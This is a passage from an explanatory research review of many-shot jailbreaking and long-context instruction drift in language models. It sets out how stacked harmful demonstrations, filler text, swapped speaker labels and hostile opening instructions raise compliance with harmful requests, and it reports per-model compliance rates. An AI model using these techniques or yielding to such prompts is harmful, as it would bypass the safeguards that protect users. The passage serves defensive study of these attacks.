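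By analogy, a model might come close to a refusal in its middle layers and then override it in its late layers by copying the compliant answers. This is testable, but a wrong label differs from a harmful answer, and refusal may work differently from classification. Removing the five heads also left more than 60% of the gap. Halawi and colleagues suggest they may have missed some of the components responsible, or that setting a head's output to zero disrupts the model in other ways.

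### In-context learning as temporary fine-tuning

Imitation could also work as a temporary form of fine-tuning. When developers fine-tune a model, they measure its error on each example and adjust its weights in the direction that reduces that error, called the negative gradient. Earlier theoretical work showed that a simplified form of attention can make equivalent adjustments as it reads examples, without changing the stored weights.

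*Mitigating Many-shot Jailbreak Attacks with One Single Demonstration* reports tests on Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. The researchers increased the number of demonstrations before a fixed harmful request from 1 to 16 and recorded the activations at the request's last token. As they added demonstrations, the activations shifted progressively from resembling those for harmful requests to resembling those for benign ones. The paper interprets this as the model moving away from the region that triggers refusal. However, the model also prepares its reply at the last token, so the shift could partly reflect the upcoming answer rather than a change in how the model represents the request.

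The paper also offers a derivation. Let Z(x) be the activations for request x, let Lᵢ be the model's error on demonstration i, and let η be the size of a training step. For a small step on N demonstrations, the activations change by approximately

ΔZ(x) ≈ −(η/N) × Σ ∇Z(x) · ∇Lᵢ

where ∇ marks how a quantity changes as the weights change. Each demonstration adds its own small push, which fits the orderly drift. But the derivation begins by defining the new activations as those that follow a training step. It shows what a training step would do, and leaves open whether reading the demonstrations does the same. The formula also divides by N, so it gives the average push. Sixteen similar demonstrations would move the activations about as far as one unless η grew with their number. A direct test would fine-tune a copy of the model on the same demonstrations and check whether its activations move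 in the same direction.

Even if reading demonstrations works like training, character inference could still be true. In the persona selection model, training itself serves as evidence about the assistant's character, so temporary training on compliant replies would favor a compliant character.

### The discovery of many-shot jailbreaking

In 2023, research groups showed that a few demonstrations in the prompt could sometimes jailbreak a model. Context windows were then too short to fit hundreds. Once they had grown, Anil and colleagues at Anthropic tested up to 256 demonstrations on Claude 2.0, GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Llama 2 70B and Mistral 7B.

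They used three kinds of task. The first consisted of requests that break AI companies' usage policies, and the second of yes-or-no questions that reveal traits such as psychopathy. In the third, users asked ordinary questions, for example about Cantonese opera, and the assistant in the demonstrations replied with insults. On the personality questions, all five models gave the psychopathic answer almost every time with about 128 demonstrations. Claude 2.0 insulted the user in more than half of its replies after about 8 demonstrations, and in more than 90% after 256.

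Requests for harmful help took more demonstrations. The table gives Claude 2.0's compliance rate, in percent, for four categories of request.

| Demonstrations | Violent or hateful | Deceptive | Discriminatory | Illegal or regulated goods |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0 |
| 8 | 0.4 | 1.2 | 0.8 | 0 |
| 16 | 0 | 5.9 | 2.0 | 0.4 |
| 64 | 13.7 | 36.7 | 33.2 | 31.3 |
| 128 | 28.9 | 51.2 | 64.5 | 39.8 |
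| 205 | 39.1 | 72.7 | 67.6 | 57.4 |

The rates were still rising at 205 demonstrations, when the prompts were nearly 70,000 tokens long. A separate part of the team used its own code to repeat the attack on a public benchmark and reached similar conclusions.

### The power law

For the probability P that the model assigns to a particular harmful reply, Anil and colleagues found a power law in the number of demonstrations, n:

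−E[log P] = C·n^(−α) + K

The left side is the average negative log-probability of the reply, which falls toward zero as the reply becomes certain. C sets the starting level, so a larger C means a more resistant model. α sets how fast resistance falls as demonstrations accumulate. K is the floor that the left side cannot fall below, however many demonstrations are added. If K were 0.5, the typical probability could never rise above e^(−0.5), or about 61%.

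For example, let α = 0.5 and K = 0, and compare a model with C = 8 to one with C = 16.

| Demonstrations (n) | −log P when C = 8 | Probability when C = 8 | Probability when C = 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 0.03% | 0.00001% |
| 16 | 2 | 14% | 2% |
| 64 | 1 | 37% | 14% |
| 256 | 0.5 | 61% | 37% |
| 1,024 | 0.25 | 78% | 61% |

Doubling C makes the reply thousands of times less likely after one demonstration, but if α is 0.5, an attacker can offset this with four times as many demonstrations. In general, doubling C multiplies the number of demonstrations needed by 2^(1/α), which is 16 if α is 0.25 and only 2 if α is 1. Much of the research on remedies therefore examines whether training changes only C or also α.

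The probabilities in the example suit short replies such as "yes". Any particular reply several sentences long is improbable even from a fully compliant model, because the model could phrase it in many other ways. For Claude 2.0's harmful replies, −log P stayed in the hundreds while the compliance rate rose above 50%. Researchers therefore still need to sample replies to learn how often a model complies. The law also has no finite value at zero demonstrations, so Anil and colleagues propose a variant, C·(1 + n/n₀)^(−α) + K, which levels off when n is much smaller than the constant n₀.

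### How far the power law supports imitation

The main argument for imitation is that learning harmless tasks from examples follows the same kind of curve as the attack. Anil and colleagues gave the base model of Claude 2.0 increasing numbers of examples from six ordinary question-answering datasets, on subjects including logic, trivia and common sense. Performance again followed power laws in the number of examples. If a model learns to answer trivia in the expected style through general circuits for in-context learning, the simplest assumption is that it learns to comply with harmful requests through the same circuits. This would also explain why the attack is hard to remove without making the model worse at learning from examples.

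In the Claude 2.0 family, larger models had larger exponents and needed fewer demonstrations to reach a given probability of a harmful reply, as one would expect if the attack exploits a skill that improves with scale. But whether larger models learn faster appears to depend on the task. In an older family of models with up to 52 billion parameters, a formula with the same exponent for every size fitted the results on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, and GSM8K, a set of school math problems, and size affected only the floor. That formula didn't fit the results on the psychopathy questions.

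However, two processes can follow the same curve through different mechanisms. Any process that improves with more examples, but by less each time, could follow a power law or something close to it. A model that infers a hidden task from trivia questions and a hidden character from harmful exchanges would also learn from the examples in both cases.

The curve is evidence against the simplest version of inference. In the earlier Bayes' rule example, the odds of the compliant character start at 1 to 1,000 and double with every demonstration. Going from 20 demonstrations to 40 would then shrink −log P about a millionfold, whereas under a power law with α = 0.5 and K = 0 it shrinks by only 29%. The discount in the belief model makes −log P fall more slowly. Averaging over many requests, some of which need far more evidence than others, could also make a steep curve look like a power law.

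Anil and colleagues sketched how attention could produce the curve. In their toy model, early layers summarize each demonstration at its last token, one attention head averages these summaries, and later layers use the average to answer the final request. As the number of demonstrations, n, grows, the average gets closer to its long-run value, and its random error shrinks as 1/√n. But errors in opposite directions cancel to a first approximation, so the expected probability of success approaches its limit as 1/n, a power law with an exponent of 1.

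They also describe a second way to get the same exponent. The head gives some attention to a marker at the start of the context, and as demonstrations fill the context, that share falls roughly as 1/n. The arithmetic is the same as in attention decay, although the marker carries no safety instructions. A power law could therefore come from averaging examples, from losing attention to the start, or from both.

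The toy model remains a proposal because the researchers left testing it to future work. Its basic form also predicts an exponent of 1 in every case, while the measured exponents varied with model size. Although they present it as a study of induction heads, its central step condenses many examples into one vector, as function vector heads do, and literal copying is only a special case. Researchers could test the model by disabling the heads it describes during a many-shot attack and checking whether α falls toward zero.

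### Many-shot jailbreaking in later models

Experiments from 2025 confirm that newer open models are vulnerable, but their results differ on the shape of the curve relating the number of demonstrations to the attack's effectiveness. Ackerman and Panickssery found that the power law also holds for Llama-3.1-8B. Four demonstrations rarely worked, but 48 often led the model to give harmful answers or insult the user. Further training on examples of the attack made the curve much flatter.

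Kim and colleagues measured how often Llama 3.1, Llama 3.2 and Qwen 2.5 complied with 50 clearly harmful requests as demonstrations were added to the prompt. Compliance did not rise steadily. When the prompt opened with an instruction that encouraged misbehavior, compliance peaked at about 512 to 1,024 tokens, fell as the researchers added more demonstrations, and rose again near the maximum context length. When the opening instruction asked for safe behavior, the models mostly resisted until the prompt neared that maximum.

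They also filled contexts of equal length with 128, 512 or 2,048 demonstrations. Success depended mainly on the length of the context and much less on the number of demonstrations. This is hard to explain if each demonstration counts equally, whether as a pattern to copy or as evidence about a character. Longer demonstrations contain more text to copy and more evidence, however, which could offset their smaller number. Neither explanation predicts the dip in the middle, which Kim and colleagues take as a sign that something besides in-context learning is involved. Their demonstrations came from public datasets, and they suggest the attack may work better with harmful material the model has not seen before.

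These models date from 2024, and more recent commercial models may respond differently. Cisco's *proprietary problems*, a report from the network and security company, gives figures for two later models, but for single-turn and multi-turn attacks rather than many-shot prompts. Single-turn attacks succeeded 2.19% of the time against Claude Opus 4.5 and 2.74% against GPT-5.4. The rates for multi-turn attacks were 11.16% and 24.68%. In multi-turn attacks the model writes its own replies, so these figures don't measure how readily either model would copy replies written by an attacker.

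## How attention to the system prompt falls as a conversation grows

Character inference and pattern imitation depend on what the added text contains. In attention decay, added text weakens the system prompt mainly by taking attention away from it.

### Dilution

For each attention head, π(t) is the share of attention that goes to the system prompt when the context is t tokens long. If the head spread its attention evenly across the context, π(t) would equal s/t, where s is the number of tokens in the system prompt.

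Trained heads favor some tokens over others. Suppose a head gives each system-prompt token k times the weight of any other token. Then

π(t) = ks / (ks + t − s)

For a 200-token prompt, this gives:

| Context length (tokens) | Even attention (k = 1) | k = 10 | k = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 20% | 71% | 96% |
| 10,000 | 2% | 17% | 67% |
| 100,000 | 0.2% | 2% | 17% |

A fixed preference delays the decline without preventing it. To keep π(t) constant, the head would have to increase k as the conversation grew.

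*A Conditional No-Hair Theorem for Transformers* (Xiang, 2026) proves that k has a ceiling in most current transformers. Their normalization steps keep the scores that determine the attention weights within a fixed range, so the prompt's share must eventually shrink toward zero. But the ceiling can be very high. In the early layers of a trained model with 160 million parameters, Xiang found that the most heavily weighted token typically got more than ten million times the weight of the least weighted one. A head with that range could in principle keep attending to a short prompt in a context of a million tokens. The theorem therefore doesn't establish whether attention falls in real conversations.

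### Two chatbots in conversation

Li and colleagues measured instruction drift by having two copies of the same chatbot, each with its own system prompt, talk to each other. One copy played the user and the other played the assistant, whose behavior the researchers tested. The simulated user opened with a question such as "What's your take on celebrity culture?", and the conversation ran for eight rounds.

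To test the assistant at a given round, the researchers went back to that point and replaced the user's message with a probe question. A short program scored the answer from 0 to 1. For the system prompt "Always reply in French", the probe was a question about what a tourist does in London, and the score was a language detector's confidence that the answer was in French. The probes never became part of the conversation, so they could not affect later rounds. The full set of 100 system prompts covered languages, answer formats, multiple-choice replies, characters to play and facts to remember.

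Across 200 conversations with randomly paired system prompts, Llama 2 70B chat followed its own prompt less and less as the conversations went on. GPT-3.5 followed its prompt better, but its score still dropped by 10%.

### Attention within and between turns

The researchers also tracked π(t) through 12 conversations in the smaller Llama 2 7B and plotted the results for one attention head. The head's attention to the system prompt stayed almost constant while the assistant was writing a reply, but fell sharply from one reply to the next, after a new user message.

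If attention were spread evenly over all tokens, π(t) would fall with every new token, no matter who wrote it. A 200-token prompt would go from 20% of the attention to about 15% during a reply that ran from token 1,000 to token 1,300. This head behaved differently, so length alone can't explain its behavior.

Li and colleagues offer a geometric explanation that treats each token's activations as an arrow from a common starting point. The arrows for the system prompt point in similar directions, so they fit inside a narrow cone. Attention adds arrows together with positive weights, and any such sum of arrows inside a cone also lies inside it. The tokens that the model generates from the prompt therefore stay in or near the cone.

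When a user's message introduces a new topic or language, its arrows can point outside the cone. The smallest cone that holds the whole conversation then widens, and the model's next reply can use the added space. The original cone becomes a smaller part of the total, which Li and colleagues treat as the counterpart of a falling π(t). They prove that if user tokens pointed in random directions, the cone would almost certainly fill the entire space after about four tokens per dimension, or roughly 33,000 tokens for Llama 2 70B, which has 8,192 dimensions.

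The proof applies to a simplified transformer without normalization or the layers that process each token separately. It also assumes that the attention weights never move an arrow out of the cone. More importantly, it describes where the arrows point but not how much attention each one gets. Attention is still divided between the system prompt and the tokens inside the cone, so the plateau within a reply does not follow from the geometry alone.

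### From co-occurrence to cause

Li and colleagues write that they observed "merely the co-occurrence" of instruction drift and attention decay. Many other things change as a conversation grows, including the number of user messages and the number of replies that have strayed from the prompt. The drift and attention measurements also came mainly from different models, one ten times the size of the other.

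Attention weights are also an imperfect measure of influence. Many trained heads put a large share of their attention on the first token of the context, called an attention sink, regardless of what that token is. If the system prompt contains this token, π(t) can be high even when the head draws little information from the instructions. *HIPO* (2026), which compares a model's attention before and after training it to respect system prompts, likewise cautions that attention weights are not strict causal proof.

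Xiang measured influence through activations instead, running a model on two different prompts followed by the same text. Any difference in the activations over that shared text had to come from the prompts. In trained models with 160 million to 1.5 billion parameters, the difference shrank roughly as t^(−α), where t is the number of tokens since the prompt. Beyond the first layers, α was usually between 0.55 and 0.7. At α = 0.6, the difference after 1,000 tokens is about a quarter of what it was after 100. The difference shrank at about the same rate whether the prompts were two unrelated sentences or two sentences that differed by one word.

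To test whether dilution caused the fading, Xiang added approximately log(t/s) to the attention scores of the prompt tokens, which multiplies their weight relative to other tokens by about t/s and offsets the growth of the context. In the last layer of the smallest model, α fell from 0.65 to 0.25, so the prompt's trace faded much more slowly. As a control, Xiang applied the same average boost to a passage right after the prompt, and α fell only to 0.53.

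The boosts also made the model worse at predicting text, but this damage does not explain the result. A half-strength boost to the prompt lowered α to 0.48 and raised perplexity, a measure of prediction error, by 2.6%. The control raised perplexity by 10.3% but had less effect on α.

The same method can test the cone argument, which implies that a model's own text should do little to weaken the prompt. In a preliminary run with a few handwritten prompts, Xiang found that the trace faded at nearly the same rate whether the model or a person had written the text that followed. The run used continuous passages with no change of speaker, so it doesn't reproduce Li and colleagues' conversations. Still, the result makes it less likely that generated text in general does little to weaken the prompt.

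Increasing attention to the prompt also changes behavior. Xiang told a chat model with 0.5 billion parameters to answer only in French and had it generate 2,048 tokens. A half-strength attention boost raised the share of samples entirely in French from 31% to 94%. *Spotlight Your Instructions* (2026) reports that raising the share of attention on chosen parts of a prompt improves instruction following across several tasks and model sizes. Li and colleagues' remedy, split-softmax, uses the same principle.

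However, a remedy can work without reversing the original cause. In a slightly larger model, Xiang found that a constant boost in attention to the instruction helped as much as one that grew to offset dilution.

### Adopting the partner's instruction

Li and colleagues found that the assistant drifted from its own system prompt and gradually adopted the simulated user's. Fading instructions alone can't explain this adoption. The assistant never saw the simulated user's prompt, only the messages written under it. To measure the adoption, the researchers asked the assistant the simulated user's probe question and scored the answer with the simulated user's program. If the simulated user was told to be joyful, for instance, the program measured how positive the assistant's answer was.

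A model that had merely stopped attending to its system prompt should return to its default behavior. If the prompt had told it to answer in French, it would stop doing so, but it would have no reason to become unusually cheerful. If it did become cheerful, the conversation must have supplied that behavior, either as a pattern to copy or as evidence about what kind of speaker belongs in the conversation.

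*Instruction Following by Principled Attention Boosting of Large Language Models* treats instruction following as a competition between rules in the instructions and rules that the model derives from the rest of the context, with attention influencing which rules prevail. When the system prompt loses attention, the rules derived from the rest of the context gain influence. On this account, attention decay explains why the old behavior weakens, and copying or inference explains what replaces it.

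In *We Are What We Repeatedly Do*, Robinette, Hard and colleagues (2026) varied the rival pattern while keeping length almost the same. They built conversations of 10, 25 and 50 turns around simple instructions, such as answering in bullet points. They edited the assistant's earlier replies so that all of them followed the instruction in one version and broke it in another. The 50-turn question-and-answer conversations averaged 4,745 tokens when the replies followed the instruction and 4,865 when they broke it.

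All four models (Gemma 7B, Gemma 2 27B, Llama 3 8B and Llama 3 70B) followed the instruction far more often when the earlier replies had done so, whereas dilution predicts almost identical results for the two versions. In the two smallest models, a run of compliant replies kept compliance high even when the researchers left the instruction out. The pattern of earlier replies also mattered more than whether the instruction appeared once or in every user message, although the larger models depended more on the instruction itself.

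Conversation length had a separate effect in at least one model. In a further test, the assistant's replies followed the instruction until the researchers inserted a single violation five turns before the end. Gemma 2 27B then complied 74% of the time in 10-turn conversations but only 32% of the time in 50-turn ones. Greater distance from the instruction better explains this drop than a simple weighing of good replies against bad ones, because the longer conversations contained more good replies. However, compliance in Gemma 7B barely changed with length.

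The instructions in these conversations were in user messages. *IHDec* (2026) tested conflicts between system prompts and user instructions and found that models followed the system prompt least well when users contradicted it twice over several turns. It links much of the problem to the conversation history, which reinforces the format the user asked for.

### Drift in newer models

Newer models than those Li and colleagues tested also drift. *SEQUOR* (2026) tested how well recent models follow realistic constraints on style, language and format over 50 turns. According to *Instruction Capacity* (2026), which summarizes the results, accuracy fell by more than 11% from the first turn to the last with one constraint, and by more than 38% with several at once. Replacing a constraint partway through brought accuracy back to its initial level, but it then declined faster. Attention decay and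 copying both predict this recovery, the first because the new constraint is recent and the second because no earlier reply has yet broken it.

In *Prompting Against Persona Drift*, Leins, Haase and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 5 and two open models. Each model played a student with ADHD telling a friend about the school day. Four models rated the student's symptoms on a scale from 0 to 54 after every fourth turn. In 200 conversations without reminders, the average score fell from 27.5 to 7.6 over 28 turns. Reminders slowed the decline but did not stop it.

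The friend asked sympathetic follow-up questions and showed no competing behavior to imitate, so attention decay seems a better explanation for this drift than for the partner effect. However, the study did not measure attention, and the student's own earlier replies could have become a pattern to imitate once the symptoms began to weaken.

An instruction can also lose influence without disappearing. *Instruction Adherence in Coding Agent Configuration Files* (2026) studied coding agents that had an instruction to follow for each function they wrote. The agents complied less often as they wrote more functions, but they still complied 55% of the time after the first omission.

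The system prompt's distance from the current message may matter less than whether it conflicts with a stronger habit of the model. In *Deficient Executive Control in Transformer Attention*, Patel, Wang and Fan (2025) gave language models the Stroop test, in which the task is to name the ink color of mismatched color words, such as "red" printed in blue. The models failed as the lists grew longer. Patel and colleagues conclude that transformer attention lacks executive control, the ability to keep to a task when a stronger habit interferes with it.

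*AI fails classic attention test*, a 2026 news release from PNAS Nexus, includes an example in which Claude 3.5 Sonnet correctly identified the test but got only seven of ten ink colors right. That model is several generations old, but the example shows that a model can recognize a task and still perform it badly, even in a very short context. A conversation that gradually adds conflicting examples might therefore override an instruction that the model can still use.

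### Refusals without a system prompt

These experiments all concern instructions in the context, so they don't address the objection that safety training is stored in the weights. A safety-trained model usually refuses an openly harmful request even with no system prompt. If attention to the system prompt falls, the model should therefore return to its trained defaults, which include refusing such requests.

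If the system prompt encourages misbehavior, the model should behave better as the prompt loses influence. Kim and colleagues found that compliance dipped after an opening instruction of this kind, then rose near the maximum context length. The instruction's fading influence might explain the dip but not the rise, because the instruction should have been weakest by then.

The best reply is still that a model's trained tendency to refuse depends on cues near the start of the context, such as the system prompt or the markers that introduce the assistant. Safety training could create this dependence if most of it uses short conversations. Li and colleagues report some indirect support from Llama 2 7B, which gave more attention to its system prompt after training on human feedback, although that attention still declined during conversations. Post-training may therefore work partly by directing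 attention to the start of the context.

In multi-turn escalation, the early messages may also contain the clearest signs of what the user wants. They lose attention just as the system prompt does, so the model could comply with a final request that looks harmless by itself. This version of the explanation doesn't fit many-shot jailbreaking, where the harmful request comes last and is usually explicit.

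The reply makes attention decay more plausible, but it changes the explanation to one in which the model loses attention to cues that nobody has identified. Anyone defending this explanation would have to specify those cues before deriving testable predictions from it.

Attention decay is a more plausible explanation when the broken rule exists only in the system prompt. If the travel assistant's ban on naming restaurants appeared only there, nothing in the weights would enforce it once the prompt stopped influencing the replies.

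The causal evidence so far comes from small models and harmless instructions. Raising attention to a prompt slows the loss of its trace in the activations and can make a model follow it better. Robinette and colleagues come closest to testing refusal with instructions to keep a password secret or avoid words such as "bomb". A direct test would raise attention to the system prompt during a many-shot attack, apply an equal boost to other text as a control, and compare the compliance rates. Repeating the attack without a system prompt would show how much of the effect depends on having one.

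## What happens when the examples are off-topic, harmless or meaningless

Character inference and pattern imitation predict that the content of a long context matters, whereas attention decay predicts that only its length matters. Researchers have tested these predictions by changing the subject of the demonstrations, relabeling the speakers, and replacing harmful exchanges with harmless or meaningless ones. Their results conflict, sometimes for the same model.

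### Demonstrations on other subjects

Someone who wants forbidden information usually can't write demonstrations that already contain it, so Anil and colleagues tested whether demonstrations on other subjects would work against Claude 2.0. In the main test, the final request was about deception, and the demonstrations came either from the discrimination category alone or from all three other categories.

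Demonstrations of discrimination alone failed, while the broad mixture worked about as well as demonstrations of deception. Deception seems to have been a favorable case, because when the researchers repeated the broad test with each category as the target, off-topic demonstrations were somewhat less effective in most categories. Compliance still rose steadily as the number of demonstrations grew.

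Attention decay doesn't predict the difference, since a demonstration about discrimination pushes the start of the context back about as far as any other. Character inference does predict it if several characters are possible, such as an assistant that refuses all harmful requests, one that is lax only about discrimination, and one that complies with everything. Suppose the odds against the refusing assistant start at 1 to 1,000 for the lax one and 1 to 100,000 for the fully compliant one, and each demonstration doubles the odds of any character that would have given the reply it shows.

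| Demonstrations | Odds of the lax assistant | Odds of the fully compliant assistant | Probability of the fully compliant assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 on discrimination | 1,049 | 10.5 | 1% |
| 7 on discrimination, 13 on other subjects | 0.13 | 10.5 | 90% |

In the first row, more demonstrations about discrimination would not help distinguish the two rivals, because both explain them equally well. In the second, the lax assistant would have refused 13 of the requests, so the replies to those requests support only the fully compliant one. A broad set of demonstrations suggests a general trait because it rules out the narrower ones.

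Imitating a general rule could produce the same result. In the attention model that Anil and colleagues sketched to explain their power law, one head averages summaries of the demonstrations. Suppose each summary has a shared part, "answer the request", and a part specific to its subject. If all the demonstrations are about discrimination, the average keeps both parts at full strength and amounts to "answer requests about discrimination". If they are spread evenly over three subjects, the shared part stays at full strength, but each specific part shrinks to a third. The average is then closer to a general rule of compliance, which the model needs no character to follow. The result is evidence against copying that depends on a close match between old and new requests, but it fits both a general rule and a general trait.

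The test also used only one narrow source, discrimination, which may be a poor one. In the samples Anil and colleagues print, the replies about deception and illegal goods are numbered steps, while the reply about discrimination is a paragraph of argument. The broad mixture may have worked partly because it contained replies in the right form.

### Changed speaker labels

Anil and colleagues also changed the labels that mark who is speaking. They swapped the user and assistant labels, translated them into another language, or replaced them with "Question" and "Answer". They tested this only on the task with insulting replies.

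The changes shifted the power law's intercept (C), which sets its starting level, but had little effect on its slope (α), which describes how fast resistance falls. If anything, the attack worked better with unfamiliar labels. The researchers suggest this is because such prompts differ from those in safety training.

Character inference can still explain the result when the labels are swapped. The insults appear under the user's label and the polite questions under the assistant's, so a model that took the labels literally would conclude that the user is the rude one. The swap apparently covered the whole prompt, including the final exchange, so the model had to write the next line for the speaker labeled as the user, who had been rude all along. The experiment shows that a model can learn how a speaker behaves under an unexpected label, but not that the model has changed its estimate of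 its own assistant character.

The researchers examined activations to see how a model handles unfamiliar labels. They used 1,000 conversations to compute a direction from the user label to the assistant label. In 100 other conversations, they replaced the labels with unrelated words such as "banana" and "orange". Within a few exchanges, the activations at each word aligned with the role it stood for. When the assistant spoke first, the model initially represented the two roles the wrong way round, but it also corrected this within a few exchanges.

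The model therefore infers each speaker's role partly from what that speaker writes. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) also found that models' internal representations of who is speaking depend more on the style of the text than on its label.

These findings suggest a version of character inference in which each demonstration counts as evidence about a speaker's role, whatever its label. Unfamiliar labels would change the starting odds, because safety training used the familiar ones, but each demonstration would add as much evidence as before. That would explain why the intercept changed but the slope didn't. However, a model that had merely learned "the second speaker insults the first" would also learn at the same speed under any labels. The test used insults, which are easy to copy, and nobody has reported repeating it with requests for harmful help.

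### Harmless exchanges and filler

Kim and colleagues replaced the harmful demonstrations with harmless exchanges, ordinary prose or meaningless text. The exchanges came from a general training dataset and covered tasks such as arithmetic and translation. The prose came from essays, and the meaningless text was *lorem ipsum*, the scrambled Latin that designers use as a placeholder.

The table gives the compliance rate, in percent, for 50 harmful requests after 8 exchanges (about 2,000 tokens) and after 512 (about 128,000 tokens). In all these runs, the context began with an instruction telling the model to ignore its restrictions.

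| Model | No exchanges | 8 harmful | 8 harmless | 8 meaningless | 512 harmful | 512 harmless | 512 meaningless |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 10 | 9 | 8 | 18 | 87 | 71 | 10 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 36 | 29 | 58 | 72 | 14 | 4 | 12 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 7 | 4 | 26 | 15 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 6 | 10 | 20 | 26 | 0 | 2 | 5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 2 | 0 | 22 | 40 | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 3 | 4 | 90 | 61 | 85 | 33 | 76 |

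With 8 exchanges, the harmless examples worked better than the harmful ones in five of the six models, and the meaningless examples worked better than the harmful ones in all six. Kim and colleagues conclude that context length matters most and that models develop a general tendency to respond, whatever the examples contain.

The table supports only part of this conclusion. In Llama-3.1-70B, compliance after 8 exchanges ranges from 4% to 90% across the three columns, which would be nearly equal if length alone determined compliance. The ranking of the columns also changes with length. After 512 exchanges, harmful demonstrations worked better than harmless ones in the two models with high compliance, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-70B.

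A rule such as "answer every request" could explain why harmless exchanges work, but not the effect of essays, which contain no requests. Llama-3.1-70B complied with 3% of requests after about 500 tokens of essays, 91% after 8,000 and 15% after 128,000. Character inference doesn't predict this either, because the essays don't show an assistant doing anything.

Character inference also has difficulty explaining the effect of repeated exchanges. After 512 copies of one harmless exchange, Llama-3.1-70B complied with 85% of the requests, compared with 33% after 512 different ones. A reasoner learns almost nothing about a character from seeing the same exchange again, so the copies should have had less effect than the different exchanges.

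The choice of exchange also seemed to matter a great deal in these runs. When the context held a single harmful exchange, Llama-3.1-70B complied with 32% of requests on average, with a standard deviation of 31 points across five runs. Some of the differences after eight exchanges may therefore be due to which eight the researchers happened to use.

Safety training could explain why harmful demonstrations often produced less compliance than harmless ones. Llama 3.1's developers reported training it to resist many-shot attacks. Kim and colleagues found that the base version of Llama-3.1-8B complied more after harmful exchanges than after harmless ones, while the safety-trained version did the opposite. For a model trained this way, a run of harmful exchanges is both an example of an assistant complying and a sign of an attack. If the sign of an attack lowers compliance as much as the example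 raises it, the compliance rate can stay low even though the model has learned from the demonstrations.

Mixing subjects did not consistently increase compliance. At full length, Llama-3.1-70B complied with 85% of requests after demonstrations on mixed subjects, 98% after those about cybersecurity and 100% after those about crime. This appears to contradict Anil and colleagues, but the two tests differed. Kim and colleagues used the same 50 requests throughout and did not keep the demonstrations off-topic, so some demonstrations probably matched the subject of the request.

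Their data also suggest a different reason why narrow demonstrations failed in the earlier study. Anil and colleagues may have tested an unusually weak subject, discrimination. Of the six subjects that the later study tested separately at full length, discrimination gave the lowest compliance in Llama-3.1-70B (43%) and Qwen2.5-14B (32%), and the second lowest in Qwen2.5-7B (73%).

### The hostile instruction at the start

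Every run with harmless or meaningless text also included the hostile instruction, so those runs can't show that such text breaks down refusals by itself. The text may have changed how the model responded to the instruction. The model can easily recognize an attack when a harmful request directly follows a blatant instruction to misbehave. Separating the two by several thousand tokens might make the attack less obvious while the instruction keeps some influence. Harmless exchanges could also suggest that the assistant has accepted the instruction, since they show it cooperating afterward.

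When Kim and colleagues used an ordinary opening instruction, they tested only harmful demonstrations. The models mostly resisted until the context was nearly full. At 512 demonstrations, compliance reached 92% in Qwen2.5-7B, 78% in Llama-3.1-70B and 22% in Qwen2.5-14B. It was 4% in Qwen2.5-72B and zero in the two smaller Llama models. Harmful demonstrations can therefore work without a hostile instruction, at least near the maximum context length. Without matching runs for harmless text, we cannot tell how much of this effect came from length alone.

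*Jailbreaking in the Haystack* (2025) tested filler without a hostile instruction and found that lengthening this harmless context was enough to raise compliance from 23.7% to 58.8% in Llama-3.1-8B and from 23.7% to 42.5% in Qwen2.5-7B.

In *When Refusals Fail*, Hadeliya, Jauhar and colleagues (2025) found that random filler can raise or lower refusal rates, depending on the model. They gave harmful tasks to agents, which are models that use tools to carry out a task in several steps, and added up to 200,000 random tokens after the task description. GPT-4.1-nano refused about 5% of the tasks without filler and about 40% with the maximum amount. GPT-5 refused most tasks at every length tested. Grok 4 Fast's refusal rate fell from about 80% to 10% according to the paper's abstract, or to about 40% according to its results.

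Attention decay could account for the fall in Grok 4 Fast's refusals, since the filler separated the task from the reply. But that model also lost almost all its ability to complete harmless tasks at 200,000 tokens, so its safety behavior may have failed as part of that wider decline. The rise in GPT-4.1-nano's refusals is the opposite of what attention decay predicts. Hadeliya and colleagues suspect that something other than safety training triggered some of these refusals.

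### Mixing harmless and harmful demonstrations

In *What Do Safety-Aligned LLMs Learn From Mixed Compliance Demonstrations?*, Dai and Patel (2026) put harmless and harmful demonstrations in the same context and varied the number of each. They do not describe using any hostile instruction. A version of GPT-OSS-20B with its refusals removed wrote the replies in both kinds of demonstration, which kept their style similar. They tested 1,404 harmful requests, each with two random selections of demonstrations.

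They compared three hypotheses about the probability of compliance after N_b harmless (benign) and N_h harmful demonstrations:

- **Total count.** Only the sum N_b + N_h matters, because every demonstration teaches the model that the assistant complies.
- **Harmful count.** Only N_h matters. The model already answers harmless requests, so it learns nothing from seeing more of them answered.
- **Joint count.** Both numbers matter. Harmless demonstrations may raise compliance with harmful requests (amplification) or lower it (dilution).

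Dai and Patel tested the total-count hypothesis by holding the number of demonstrations fixed, at values from 4 to 128, and raising the harmful share from zero to 100%. Compliance generally rose with the harmful share in Llama-3.1-8B, OLMo-3.1-32B and Gemma-4-31B, which rules out the hypothesis for those models. GPT-OSS-20B rarely complied in any condition, and the differences between conditions were small.

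The result held when the harmless requests were harmful ones rewritten with the same sentence structure but an innocent aim, such as building a PC. The models were therefore responding to the harmfulness of the requests and not just to their form. This is evidence against both purely superficial imitation and simple attention decay.

To choose between the other two hypotheses, the researchers kept 8, 16 or 32 harmful demonstrations and added harmless ones before them. They fitted the equation

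log-odds of compliance = β₀ + β₁ log(N_h + 1) + β₂ log(N_b + 1)

Adding N_b harmless demonstrations multiplies the odds of compliance by (N_b + 1)^β₂. The odds rise if β₂ is positive (amplification), fall if it is negative (dilution) and stay the same if it is zero. The last column gives the multiplier for 31 harmless demonstrations.

| Model | β₂ | Effect | Odds multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|
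| Llama-3.1-8B | −0.178 | Dilution | 0.54 |
| Gemma-4-31B | −0.201 | Dilution | 0.50 |
| OLMo-3.1-32B | −0.012 | None detected | 0.96 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | +0.032 | Slight amplification | 1.12 |

In Llama and Gemma, 31 harmless demonstrations roughly halve the odds. If the compliance rate was 50% before, it falls to about a third.

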